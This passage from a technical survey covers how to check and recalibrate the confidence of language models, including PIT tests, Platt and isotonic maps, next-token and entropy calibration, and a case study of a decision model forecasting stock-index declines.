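The limit applies only when the map receives a single number. If an analyst has the probabilities of all k options, a high temperature moves each towards 1/k, which can be far below one half. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applied temperature scaling in this way to decisions with 11 or more options. The median confidence was 0.999 before scaling, and the middle 80% of values ran from 0.41 to 0.93 afterwards.

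All these methods need a numerical confidence, but many answers express confidence only in words such as "likely". In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) treat each such phrase as a distribution over probabilities and learn which phrases to replace. Their correction might change 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe".

### What the random draw costs

Each randomised PIT value combines an outcome with a random number, and at high confidence most of the variation comes from the random number. PIT values average (1 − p)/2 for wrong answers and 1 − p/2 for right ones, a difference of one half. For a calibrated model, the outcome therefore contributes a variance of p(1 − p)/4, out of a total of 1/12. Its share is

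3p(1 − p),

which is 75% at a confidence of 0.5, 27% at 0.9 and only 3% at 0.99.

A test based on the average PIT value, like the one Knüppel recommends for small samples, loses power accordingly. Suppose a model always states 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. Counting the right answers would show a shortfall of two standard errors after about 36 answers, while averaging the randomised PIT values would take about 133. At a stated confidence of 0.99, the PIT test would need about 34 times as many answers as the count.

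A test that uses the whole histogram can do better. If every answer has the same confidence, the number of PIT values below 1 − p equals the number of wrong answers, so the histogram loses no information. When confidence varies, some information is lost because the pooled values no longer show which confidence each answer had. In the two-group example, the evidence against calibration, measured as an average log-likelihood ratio, is 0.077 per answer if the analyst keeps the confidences and 0.044 if the analyst has only the pooled PIT values. The pooled check would need about 1.7 times as many answers to provide the same evidence.

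Randomisation also makes dependence look weaker. If the errors on neighbouring answers have a correlation of 0.5 and the confidence is 0.9, the correlation of the randomised PIT values is only 0.135. The outcomes minus the stated confidences are a better basis for measuring dependence.

Resin and colleagues list several variants of the PIT that avoid the random draw. A simple one spreads each answer evenly over its jump instead of picking one point in it. The resulting histogram is the average over all possible draws, so two analysts with the same data will get the same result. But the ordinary tests of uniformity require one independent value per case, so they no longer apply.

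The betting test of Arnold and colleagues also works without random draws. A bettor who thinks the answer is right with probability r can multiply the capital by r/p after a right answer and by (1 − r)/(1 − p) after a wrong one. When p is correct, the expected multiplier is r + (1 − r) = 1, so the bet is fair.

### Reliability diagrams and double PIT calibration

A reliability diagram groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each group against that confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The two-group example would have one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and one below it, where the stated confidence is 0.9 but the share correct is 0.7. The diagram thus shows which stated confidence is wrong and what it should be. The PIT histogram shows the same error as a step at 0.1, which a reader would have to translate back into confidences.

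For right-or-wrong answers, the reliability diagram is usually the better tool. It works especially well for verbalised confidence, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Token-level confidence can differ for every answer, so someone has to choose the groups, and the choice can change the picture. Gneiting and Resin let isotonic regression choose them. The same fit splits the average score into three parts:

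average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated confidences improve on that score, and miscalibration is how much worse the original confidences score than the recalibrated ones. In the two-group example, the average Brier score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.020 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. Discrimination is tiny, so even perfectly corrected confidences would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a PIT histogram would not reveal this.

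Double PIT calibration offers a check without groups or random draws. Lu Yang proposed it in 2024 for counts, and Resin and colleagues extend it to all real-valued outcomes. It leaves the PIT values unrandomised and compares their distribution with the one the forecasts imply, instead of with a uniform distribution. Resin and colleagues prove that for two outcomes this is again equivalent to auto-calibration.

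For right-or-wrong answers, the comparison amounts to counting errors. The analyst goes from the most confident answers to the least, comparing the number of errors so far with the sum of the stated error probabilities. With 1,000 answers in the two-group example, the 500 answers at 0.9 should contain 50 errors but contain 150. Adding the 500 answers at 0.6 brings the totals to 250 expected errors and 350 actual ones, so the gap of 100 comes entirely from the answers at 0.9.

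The total number of wrong answers matters as well as the pattern of their PIT values. Resin and colleagues describe a case that translates into a model whose confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and which is wrong exactly twice as often as those confidences imply. Among the wrong answers alone, the transformed PIT values are uniform, so the problem is visible only in the total, where half the answers are wrong instead of a quarter.

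### How the maps performed in 2026

Three studies compared the maps on language models. Shen asked 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 200 calibration questions for each. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested verbalised confidence in models with 3 billion parameters, on four combinations of model and question set.

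In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) corrected three kinds of confidence from five open models: how confident an answer's wording sounded to a panel of three of these same models, token probability, and the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. They fitted the correction maps on 30% of each question set and tested them on the rest.

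The table gives the average ECE in each study. Yeh and colleagues used a version of ECE that treats each confidence as a distribution, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Study and type of confidence | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, verbalised | 0.343 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.051 | not tested |
| *Wired for Overconfidence*, verbalised | 0.452 | 0.218 | 0.022 | 0.066 | 0.151 |
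| Yeh and colleagues, wording | 0.280 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.110 |
| Yeh and colleagues, token probability | 0.262 | 0.102 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Yeh and colleagues, agreement | 0.267 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.060 |

Every map helps on average, and temperature scaling helps least. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found that temperature scaling was generally ineffective, and that the other three methods gave similar results with larger training sets.

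Recalibration made calibration worse in some cases that the averages don't show. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, binning raised the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 0.176 to 0.232. In Shen's results, Qwen2.5-14B was already well calibrated on science questions, with an ECE of 0.023, and all three maps made its calibration slightly worse. Recalibration similarly worsened some exchange-rate forecasts that needed little correction.

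### Is Platt scaling really the best?

Yeh and colleagues chose Platt scaling because it had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, and they describe isotonic regression as unstable on small calibration sets. However, ECE was only 0.005 higher after isotonic regression than after Platt scaling for each kind of confidence. The instability appeared in their other measure, faithfulness divergence, which is large when a reader would be very surprised to learn whether the answer was right. For token probability, the average divergence was 1.65 after isotonic regression and 0.50 after Platt scaling, and the isotonic results varied widely between models and datasets.

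Extreme confidences are a likely reason. If the 12 most confident calibration answers are all right, isotonic regression can assign a confidence of 1 to every later answer in that range. A single wrong answer there then gets an infinite log score, although it barely affects the ECE. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to all the answers and rarely reaches such extremes. An analyst could also make the isotonic values less extreme, for example by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each group, which would turn 12 out of 12 into 13 out of 14, or 0.93. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten answers per bin when binning, but has no such safeguard for isotonic regression.

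Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often worked with calibration sets as small as 50 examples. They studied token-level confidence on mathematical word problems, using five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They mainly measured ECE, which may be why they saw less instability.

They also found that the choice of tokens affects calibration before any correction. The tokens of the final answer often had probabilities close to 1 even when the answer was wrong, since a model that has written out faulty reasoning can still assign a very high probability to the number that follows from it. Averaging over the whole solution instead gave a lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset.

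Platt scaling has a practical advantage over isotonic regression when people use confidence to decide which answers to check. With a positive slope, it preserves the order of the answers by confidence, so it keeps every possible cut-off. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one.

Neither map makes confidence more informative. The AUROC, a standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. For Shen's smallest models it was close to 0.5, the value for guessing, and for the largest it was no higher than 0.66. A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling cut Gemma3-1B's ECE on science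 questions from 0.687 to 0.030, but the model's AUROC was 0.516 and it was right only 25.5% of the time. Its corrected confidence was probably close to 25% for nearly every answer.

### Moving a map to other questions

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that a map fitted on one part of a dataset stayed calibrated on another part. The results are less reliable across datasets. In Shen's study, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, however accurate the model was. The right correction therefore depends mostly on how hard the questions are. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

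Ma and colleagues found that transfer could work in one direction but not the other. Yeh and colleagues had better results, perhaps because all their models were overconfident on average on every dataset. Some maps learned on another dataset beat the one learned on the target dataset. After they rewrote answers to match the corrected token probabilities, a map learned on TruthfulQA reduced the ECE on MMLU by 60%, while one learned on MMLU itself reduced it by 47%. They attribute such cases to weak overconfidence on the target dataset, which leaves little to learn a map from. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the average overconfidence of the token probabilities was almost the same on both datasets, at 22.5 and 22.9 percentage points.

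### Few errors and faulty answer keys

More accurate models pose a different problem because they make few errors from which to learn a recalibration map. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions and kept 99. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight. Verbalised confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and the ECEs were only 0.029 and 0.048.

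Those ECEs are too uncertain to rank the models. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 0.92 for every answer, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.07 with ten bins of ten answers. The noise is smaller when most confidences are close to 1, but a difference of 0.02 still means little with so few errors. An isotonic map fitted to these data would depend on where eight or nine wrong answers fall in the ranking by confidence.

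The wording of the prompt added further uncertainty. Meyer and colleagues asked the models about the same answers again, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers.

Mistakes in the answer key had a larger effect on apparent calibration. Automatic marking put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86% and Sonnet's at 88%. After Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer marked wrong, corrected the mistakes and dropped one disputed question, the figures rose to 90.9% and 91.9%. They did not inspect the answers marked right in the same way, so they could have missed some that were wrongly accepted, and the corrected accuracies may be slightly too high.

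A PIT check is especially sensitive to such mistakes. If a model states 0.99 confidence and the key marks its correct answer wrong, the PIT value falls below 0.01. Among 99 calibrated answers at that confidence, about one value should be that low. Four such errors would raise the expected number to about five, which looks like severe overconfidence. Any map fitted to these outcomes would lower confidences that were correct.

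## Next-token probabilities in running text

Ordinary text tests a language model at every token, whereas a question yields only one right-or-wrong outcome. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the outcome is the token that comes next. Nobody has to mark answers, and a hundred web pages provide almost 100,000 forecasts. The obstacle to using the PIT is that tokens, unlike inflation rates, have no natural order.

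### How the order of the tokens affects the PIT

To calculate a PIT value, the analyst has to put the vocabulary's tokens in some order. If every forecast is exactly right, any order gives uniform PIT values. Otherwise, the order can determine whether the error shows up in the PIT values, as it can with multiple-choice options.

Gneiting and Resin give an example with three outcomes, which could be the possible next words after "She drank the". Suppose a model issues these three forecasts equally often:

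| Forecast for tea, milk and water | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Every forecast is wrong, but with the words in the order tea, milk, water, exactly 25% of the randomised PIT values fall in each quarter of the scale. The lowest quarter, for example, contains 25% of the cases with the first forecast (half of those where the next word is tea), 10% with the second and 40% with the third, which average 25%. If the analyst swaps milk and water, the four quarters contain 25%, 20%, 35% and 20%, so the same forecasts fail the uniformity check. Comparing each word's average forecast with how often it comes next wouldn't reveal the error, because both are one third.

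Resin and colleagues call a forecast fully calibrated if its PIT is uniform in every order and partially calibrated if it is uniform in at least one. Average calibration means that the PIT distribution, averaged over all orders, is uniform. The drinks example is only partially calibrated. It also lacks average calibration, because the average over its six orders puts 26.7% of the values in each of the two middle quarters and 23.3% in each of the outer ones.

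None of these is a practical standard for a language model. Reversing an order never changes the result, so an analyst needs to check only half of the orders, but that still leaves 1.8 million for just ten tokens, and many vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens. Averaging across orders can hide errors, as Resin and colleagues show with a four-outcome forecast that passes on average but fails in every order. Even full calibration allows large errors. In another of their examples, the PIT is uniform in every order, but the most likely outcome occurs 80% of the time when its forecast probability is two thirds and only 20% of the time when its forecast probability is one half.

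### Checks that need no order

The simplest alternative is to check only the most likely token. Top-token confidence is calibrated if, among forecasts that give their most likely token a probability p, that token comes next in a share p of cases. In the drinks example, the top word always has a forecast probability of 50% but comes next 60% of the time. Each forecast's top token is either right or wrong, so a reliability diagram works as it does for answers.

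Class-wise calibration applies the same condition to each token separately, whether or not it is the most likely one. In the drinks example, only milk fails this condition. It comes next 80% of the time when its forecast probability is 50%, and 10% of the time when its forecast probability is 25%. The probabilities for tea and water are correct on average at both levels.

A class-wise check needs enough occurrences of every token. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-ECE* that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences, and another 41% appeared at most ten times. They therefore put the probabilities of all tokens into shared bins. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500, the pooled measure had a relative standard deviation of about 8%, compared with 41% to 45% for the class-wise measure. However, errors can cancel within a shared bin if the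 model gives too much probability to one token and too little to another.

An analyst can also keep the PIT but sort each forecast's tokens from most to least probable, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. In the drinks example, 60% of the PIT values would then fall below one half, so this version detects the error.

The checks that don't require ordering the tokens also miss some miscalibrated forecasts. For example, the four-outcome forecast that fails the PIT check in every order passes both the top-token and class-wise checks.

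### Recalibrating the top token in 45 models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tests how much recalibration improves next-token forecasts. It uses 45 public checkpoints (saved versions) of base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet turned into chat assistants. The models have up to 72 billion parameters.

The map first corrects the probability p of the top token with Platt scaling, which has two parameters. If the result is g(p), the map multiplies the probability of every other token by

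(1 − g(p))/(1 − p),

so that the total remains 1. For example, if the top token goes from 0.8 to 0.7, every other probability rises by half, and a token at 0.10 moves to 0.15.

The test data came from 96 web pages in an August 2026 crawl. Because the crawl was recent, the models were less likely to have seen the pages in training. Each page supplied up to 960 predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the map on half of the pages and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows the improvement in log loss, the average log score of the tokens that came next.

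| Model family | Checkpoints | Predictions per checkpoint | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 92,160 | 0.0004% to 0.0440% |
| DataDecide | 11 | 92,160 | 0.0001% to 0.0076% |
| Qwen | 13 | 89,485 | 0.0011% to 0.0216% |
| Delphi | 11 | 87,683 | −0.0029% to 0.0171% |

The map helped 44 of the 45 checkpoints, but only slightly. The largest gain, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, was equivalent to raising the probability of the correct next token from 0.5 to 0.5005. That is about a thirtieth of the gain per forecast from the static Beta map on US inflation.

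The top token's ECE, which they measured for Pythia and Qwen, was also low, at 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.4 points if 92,160 independent predictions were spread evenly over the 15 bins, so the lowest of these values could be mostly noise. For whole answers, Yeh and colleagues found an average ECE of 26 points with token probabilities.

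A small gain doesn't prove that the forecasts are nearly calibrated, because an imperfect map removes only part of the loss that miscalibration causes. This map keeps the relative probabilities of all the other tokens, so it can't detect errors among them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore tried maps that adjust the whole distribution, including one with a separate scale and offset for each token. These maps reduced log loss more, but always by less than 0.34%.

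Flexible maps are also riskier. In an earlier test, a neural network with settings taken from much smaller character-level models increased log loss by roughly 12% to 24% on four of seven Pythia models. When a validation step was added that could keep the original forecasts, it kept them for all four.

### Why the test splits the data by text

Next-token forecasts are made one step ahead, so if they were correct, their errors would be uncorrelated, no matter how strongly the words depend on one another. Errors become correlated when, for example, the model is overconfident throughout a page written in dialect.

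Even a very small correlation between errors on the same page matters because each page has so many predictions. If we assume a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 959 × 0.01 = 10.6, and the 92,160 predictions measure average overconfidence about as precisely as 8,700 independent ones would. If the top token is right half the time, the standard error of its accuracy rises from 0.16 to 0.54 percentage points.

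Splitting the tokens at random would put parts of every page in both halves, so the measured gain could include corrections of errors specific to these 96 pages. Splitting by page prevents this. With the assumed correlation, a random split would turn a typical shared error of half a percentage point into a false gain of about 0.002% of log loss, as large as some of the real gains in the table.

The 45 results are still not independent, because all the models predicted the same pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models by resampling whole pages. The largest Qwen2.5 model's ECE was 0.76 points lower than the smallest's, with a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.95. There was no clear difference between the models with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters.

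### Entropy calibration in generated text

These tests used text written by people. When a model generates text, its own tokens become the context for later forecasts, and this context can drift away from the training data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies what then happens to the model's uncertainty.

A language model is entropy calibrated if two averages of −log p are equal, where p is the probability that the model gave to a token. The entropy is the average over tokens that the model generates, and the log loss is the average over tokens that people wrote. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but people use the first only 70% of the time. The entropy is 0.33 and the log loss is 0.76, so the model is overconfident. When the entropy is higher than the log loss, generated text tends to become incoherent.

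If a model's next-token probabilities are calibrated on human-written contexts, the average entropy of its forecasts equals its log loss. This equality may not hold on contexts that the model has written itself.

Cao and colleagues gave models from four families the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. They generated 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens for each of the three datasets. Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly at later tokens, while the entropy of the generated text rose, so the gap between the two widened. Small errors probably accumulate, with early ones causing later ones.

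This gap shrank only slowly as models got larger. The calibration error was roughly proportional to a power of model size. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponent was about −0.13 for the two kinds of prose and −0.35 for code, so a model ten times larger would have about 26% less error on prose and 55% less on code. In the older families, the error on prose hardly changed with size.

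A simple theory predicts this difference. Suppose a model goes off course whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of generating such a token shrinks with the number of training examples m as

m^(1/α − 1).

For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For the code dataset, α was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The match with the measurements is encouraging, but it covers only three datasets.

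Lowering the temperature makes generated text less random and can bring its entropy down to the log loss, but it also increases the log loss on human text. This increase fits the recalibration tests, because sharpening probabilities by much when they are already close to calibrated can only make them worse. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, has the same two effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

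Cao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can calibrate the entropy without increasing the log loss if it can accurately predict the entropy of what would follow each candidate token. The algorithm lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unusually uncertain continuations. A PIT map can't do this because it uses only the current forecast. But the algorithm needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, or about 100 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000. Cao and colleagues call it impractical, though cruder predictions of future entropy might achieve part of the benefit.

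### From token probabilities to true answers

Even perfectly calibrated next-token probabilities measure how likely text is to appear, which can differ from how likely it is to be true. If 30% of the pages that answer a question repeat a popular myth, a calibrated model should give the myth a probability of about 30%, although the myth is false.

The probability of an answer also depends on how many ways there are to write it. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a patient assessment in which "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation", which means the same, has 0.15. Rewording the prompt without changing the facts might make these 0.20 and 0.40, which changes the most likely phrase but leaves the total for urgent care at 0.60. This total is still a probability of wording, and in Dixon's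 illustration, calibrating it against a separate reference for the patient's condition lowers it to 0.51.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording is impossible for long answers, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend grouping answers by meaning or sampling the model repeatedly.

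In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

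Their explanation is that training on text penalises this kind of miscalibration. If answers with a total probability of 70% are right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of those answers would reduce the training loss. Training should therefore remove the error, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed. The usual answer to such questions in the training text must also be correct, so this doesn't fix the error when the usual answer is a myth.

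The calibration often disappears in the models people use. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version further trained on human preferences was clearly miscalibrated, while the base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated. Across the study, chat models were typically overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also made models miscalibrated on mathematics, since a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models became underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

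Ma and colleagues found that the probability of the final answer's tokens can err in the opposite direction. Suppose a model follows one line of reasoning 60% of the time and then writes 12, and otherwise follows another and writes 15. If it writes each answer with a probability of 0.99 after the corresponding reasoning, the token probability of 12 is 0.99 when it appears, even though the model gives that answer only about 60% of the time.

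Calibration doesn't prevent false statements. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a calibrated forecast gives each date a probability of about 1/365. Any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong, and a reader who sees only the date can't tell that the model was uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on such errors for base models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit applies to facts that follow no pattern and assumes the model is close to calibrated, in a weak sense that even a uniform distribution over all plausible texts would satisfy.

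To correct a model's stated confidence that its answers are true, an analyst needs answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and the record of these is much shorter. If each of the 96 web pages contained one claim to check, they would provide 96 outcomes instead of 92,160.

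## Weekly stock-index forecasts by an AI model with overlapping outcomes

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, doesn't write text. It reads a description of a situation and returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured an ECE of 0.052 over eight sets of such questions, so its probabilities were fairly well calibrated on ordinary benchmarks.

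In *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, Zając and Dyrek (2026) asked Jev the harder question of whether the Nasdaq-100 stock index would close lower in four weeks. They asked it for every Friday in their test period. Each outcome shares three of its four weeks with the next one, so the record contains much less information than the same number of independent outcomes would.

### Keeping the future out of the forecasts

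Zając and Dyrek sent all their queries about this question on 27 October 2026, when the outcomes were already known. TypeSafe AI has not published when Jev's training data end, so Jev might have learned some of the outcomes in training.

To find that date, Zając and Dyrek showed Jev pairs of statements about market events, one true and one false, and compared the probabilities it gave them. The true statement's probability was higher by 0.88 for events in 2022 and 0.91 for March 2023. The difference fell to between 0.21 and 0.45 for August to November 2024, and was about zero for January and April 2025. They therefore used only forecasts from January 2025 onwards. The test is reassuring but covers only a few events, so it can't rule out that Jev knew about some others from that period.

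The test period has 95 Fridays. The last four had no outcome yet, and the first three were used only to start one of the corrections. This leaves 88 weeks, from 24 January 2025 to 25 September 2026. When Jev reads headlines, a gap in the news data removes one of these weeks.

Any correction fitted to outcomes could use only those known at the time. On 30 May 2025, for example, the latest usable forecast was the one from 2 May. The outcomes of the 9, 16 and 23 May forecasts were not yet known. Using them would have revealed part of the outcome being forecast, because the four weeks after 23 May include three of the four weeks after 30 May.

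### Scores before and after correction

Jev received one of four inputs: the week's 50 most widely published headlines, measures of conflict and tone in news from seven regions, both of these, or recent index returns and volatility. Zając and Dyrek compared its forecasts with the base rate, the share of declines among all outcomes since 1990 that were known at the time. They also tested a Markov-switching model, which estimates from past returns whether the market is calm or turbulent.

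| Forecast | Mean | ECE | Brier score | p-value | Log score | AUROC | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.365 | 0.010 | 0.235 | – | 0.663 | 0.352 | 88 |
| Markov-switching model | 0.381 | 0.129 | 0.251 | 0.049 | 0.696 | 0.323 | 88 |
| Jev, headlines | 0.480 | 0.101 | 0.247 | 0.546 | 0.687 | 0.457 | 87 |
| after prior shift | 0.364 | 0.015 | 0.236 | 0.965 | 0.665 | 0.511 | 87 |
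| Jev, headlines and regions | 0.475 | 0.098 | 0.246 | 0.549 | 0.685 | 0.450 | 85 |
| after prior shift | 0.365 | 0.012 | 0.235 | 0.906 | 0.664 | 0.524 | 85 |
| Jev, regions | 0.453 | 0.077 | 0.240 | 0.734 | 0.673 | 0.555 | 85 |
| after prior shift | 0.367 | 0.009 | 0.235 | 0.260 | 0.662 | 0.489 | 85 |
| Jev, index returns | 0.466 | 0.091 | 0.243 | 0.621 | 0.678 | 0.515 | 88 |
| after prior shift | 0.364 | 0.011 | 0.234 | 0.646 | 0.660 | 0.549 | 88 |

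The index was lower four weeks later in about 38% of weeks. When Jev was given headlines, it forecast a 48% chance of a decline on average, which was ten points too high. The prior shift removed nearly all of this error.

The p-values are from a test of whether each Brier score differs from that of the base rate. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, which the Newey–West method adjusts for overlap. The method adds the covariances between scores one, two and three weeks apart to the ordinary variance, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. None of Jev's scores differs significantly from the base rate's before or after the shift.

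Platt scaling and isotonic regression did worse. Zając and Dyrek first applied them once 26 outcomes were known, and compared them with the base rate from July 2025. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.246 to 0.280 across the inputs, against 0.234 to 0.239 for the base rate. A logistic regression that combined Jev with the Markov-switching model scored 0.248 to 0.251.

### How the prior shift works

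The prior shift adds the same amount to the log-odds of every forecast in a given week:

logit(new pₜ) = logit(pₜ) − average of logit(p) so far + logit(base rate),

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Suppose Jev has averaged 0.48 and now states 0.50, when the base rate is 0.365. The log-odds change from 0 to 0 + 0.08 − 0.55 = −0.47, which gives a new forecast of 0.38.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds of an event equal its prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. If Jev's forecast gives the headlines the right weight but starts from the wrong prior, subtracting that prior's log-odds and adding those of the right prior corrects the forecast. The formula uses Jev's average forecast as an estimate of its prior and the base rate as the right prior.

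That stand-in works here because Jev's forecasts hardly vary, ranging only from 0.45 to 0.54 with headlines. If a model's forecasts vary widely, the shift can make calibrated forecasts miscalibrated. Suppose a model forecasts 0.02 half the time and 0.38 the other half, and both forecasts are calibrated, so the base rate is 0.20. The average log-odds correspond to a probability of only 0.10, so the shift raises the two forecasts to 0.04 and 0.58, and their mean to 0.31.

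Zając and Dyrek suggest that Jev overestimated the probability of declines because nothing in its training would have taught it how often the index falls. Deußer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Jev about many rare labels at once. It gave an average probability of 0.209 to labels that applied 4.1% of the time. The two open models they tested for comparison also overestimated rare labels, so the problem is probably not unique to Jev.

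### Why one parameter beat the fitted maps

The prior shift is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1 and the offset set mostly by historical data. The base rate is an average over about 35 years. Its standard error is about 2 percentage points, because that period contains more than 450 non-overlapping four-week windows.

The first 26 outcomes available to the fitted maps contain only six or seven non-overlapping windows. A frequency estimated from so few has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, which falls to about 10 by the end of the test. A map that learned only the average would add the square of its error to the Brier score, or roughly 0.036 at the start and 0.011 at the end. Jev's offset added only 0.010, so throughout the test a fitted map would be expected to worsen the score by more than correcting the offset could improve it.

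The slope was even harder to estimate. If the log-odds of Jev's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1, which fits their narrow range, a slope estimated from 87 independent outcomes would have a standard error of about 2.2, too large to distinguish a slope of 1 from 0 or −1. Zając and Dyrek also penalised large slopes, so their Platt scaling probably produced forecasts close to the share of declines seen so far in the test period.

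Fitted maps work better when there are enough labelled cases. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) changed the class frequencies of five benchmarks and corrected Jev with a method related to the prior shift that estimates the new frequencies without labels. On a hate-speech benchmark, this correction lowered the average ECE from 0.271 to 0.254. When they first recalibrated Jev on the benchmark's 1,921 labelled cases, the ECE fell to 0.071.

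### Ten points, or about one standard error

The 88 weeks contain only 22 separate four-week windows. With 22 outcomes, the observed frequency of declines has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the ten-point gap is only about one standard error. If the 87 outcomes with headlines were independent, the standard error would be 5.2 points and the gap would be almost two standard errors.

Counting only non-overlapping windows is slightly too strict, because the weeks in between add some information. If weekly returns are independent and normally distributed, outcomes one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.16. The variance of the average is then three times what it would be if the outcomes were independent, so 88 weeks provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. The standard error becomes 9 points, and the gap is 1.1 standard errors.

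The same calculation shows that the Newey–West weights are too small here. They inflate the variance by a factor of only 2.2 instead of 3.0, which makes the standard errors about 15% too small. Correcting this would raise the p-value for the Markov-switching model from 0.049 to roughly 0.09.

The comparison of Brier scores is even weaker. Forecasts of 0.48 and 0.365 score equally well when the event happens 42% of the time, and the observed frequency was only four percentage points lower. Raw Jev would have beaten the base rate if four or five more weeks had been followed by a decline. One bad week in the market could have produced most of those, because each weekly return counts towards four outcomes.

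The betting test of Arnold and colleagues gives a similar result. For forecasts four weeks ahead, it splits the record into four games of about 22 outcomes each. A bettor who used the long-run base rate to bet against Jev's stated probabilities would have multiplied their capital by about 1.6 in a typical game, but rejecting calibration at the 5% level requires a factor of 20.

### What the long record adds

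The test period alone therefore can't establish that Jev overestimates the chance of a decline. Better evidence comes from the 2,142 weeks since 1985. The index was lower four weeks after 36.7% of them, and Jev's average forecast of 48% is more than five standard errors above that. This comparison assumes that the headlines of 2025 and 2026 did not signal an unusually high risk of a decline, but Jev's average was nearly as high when its only input was index returns.

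A second question provides some support. Zając and Dyrek asked Jev whether the index would close more than 10% lower, which has happened after about 4% of weeks. Jev's average forecast was 24% with headlines and 16% with index returns. Such a decline followed only two of the 87 weeks, both during the sell-off of early 2025. Jev's Brier scores were 0.071 and 0.042, respectively, against 0.023 for the base rate, with p-values below 0.001.

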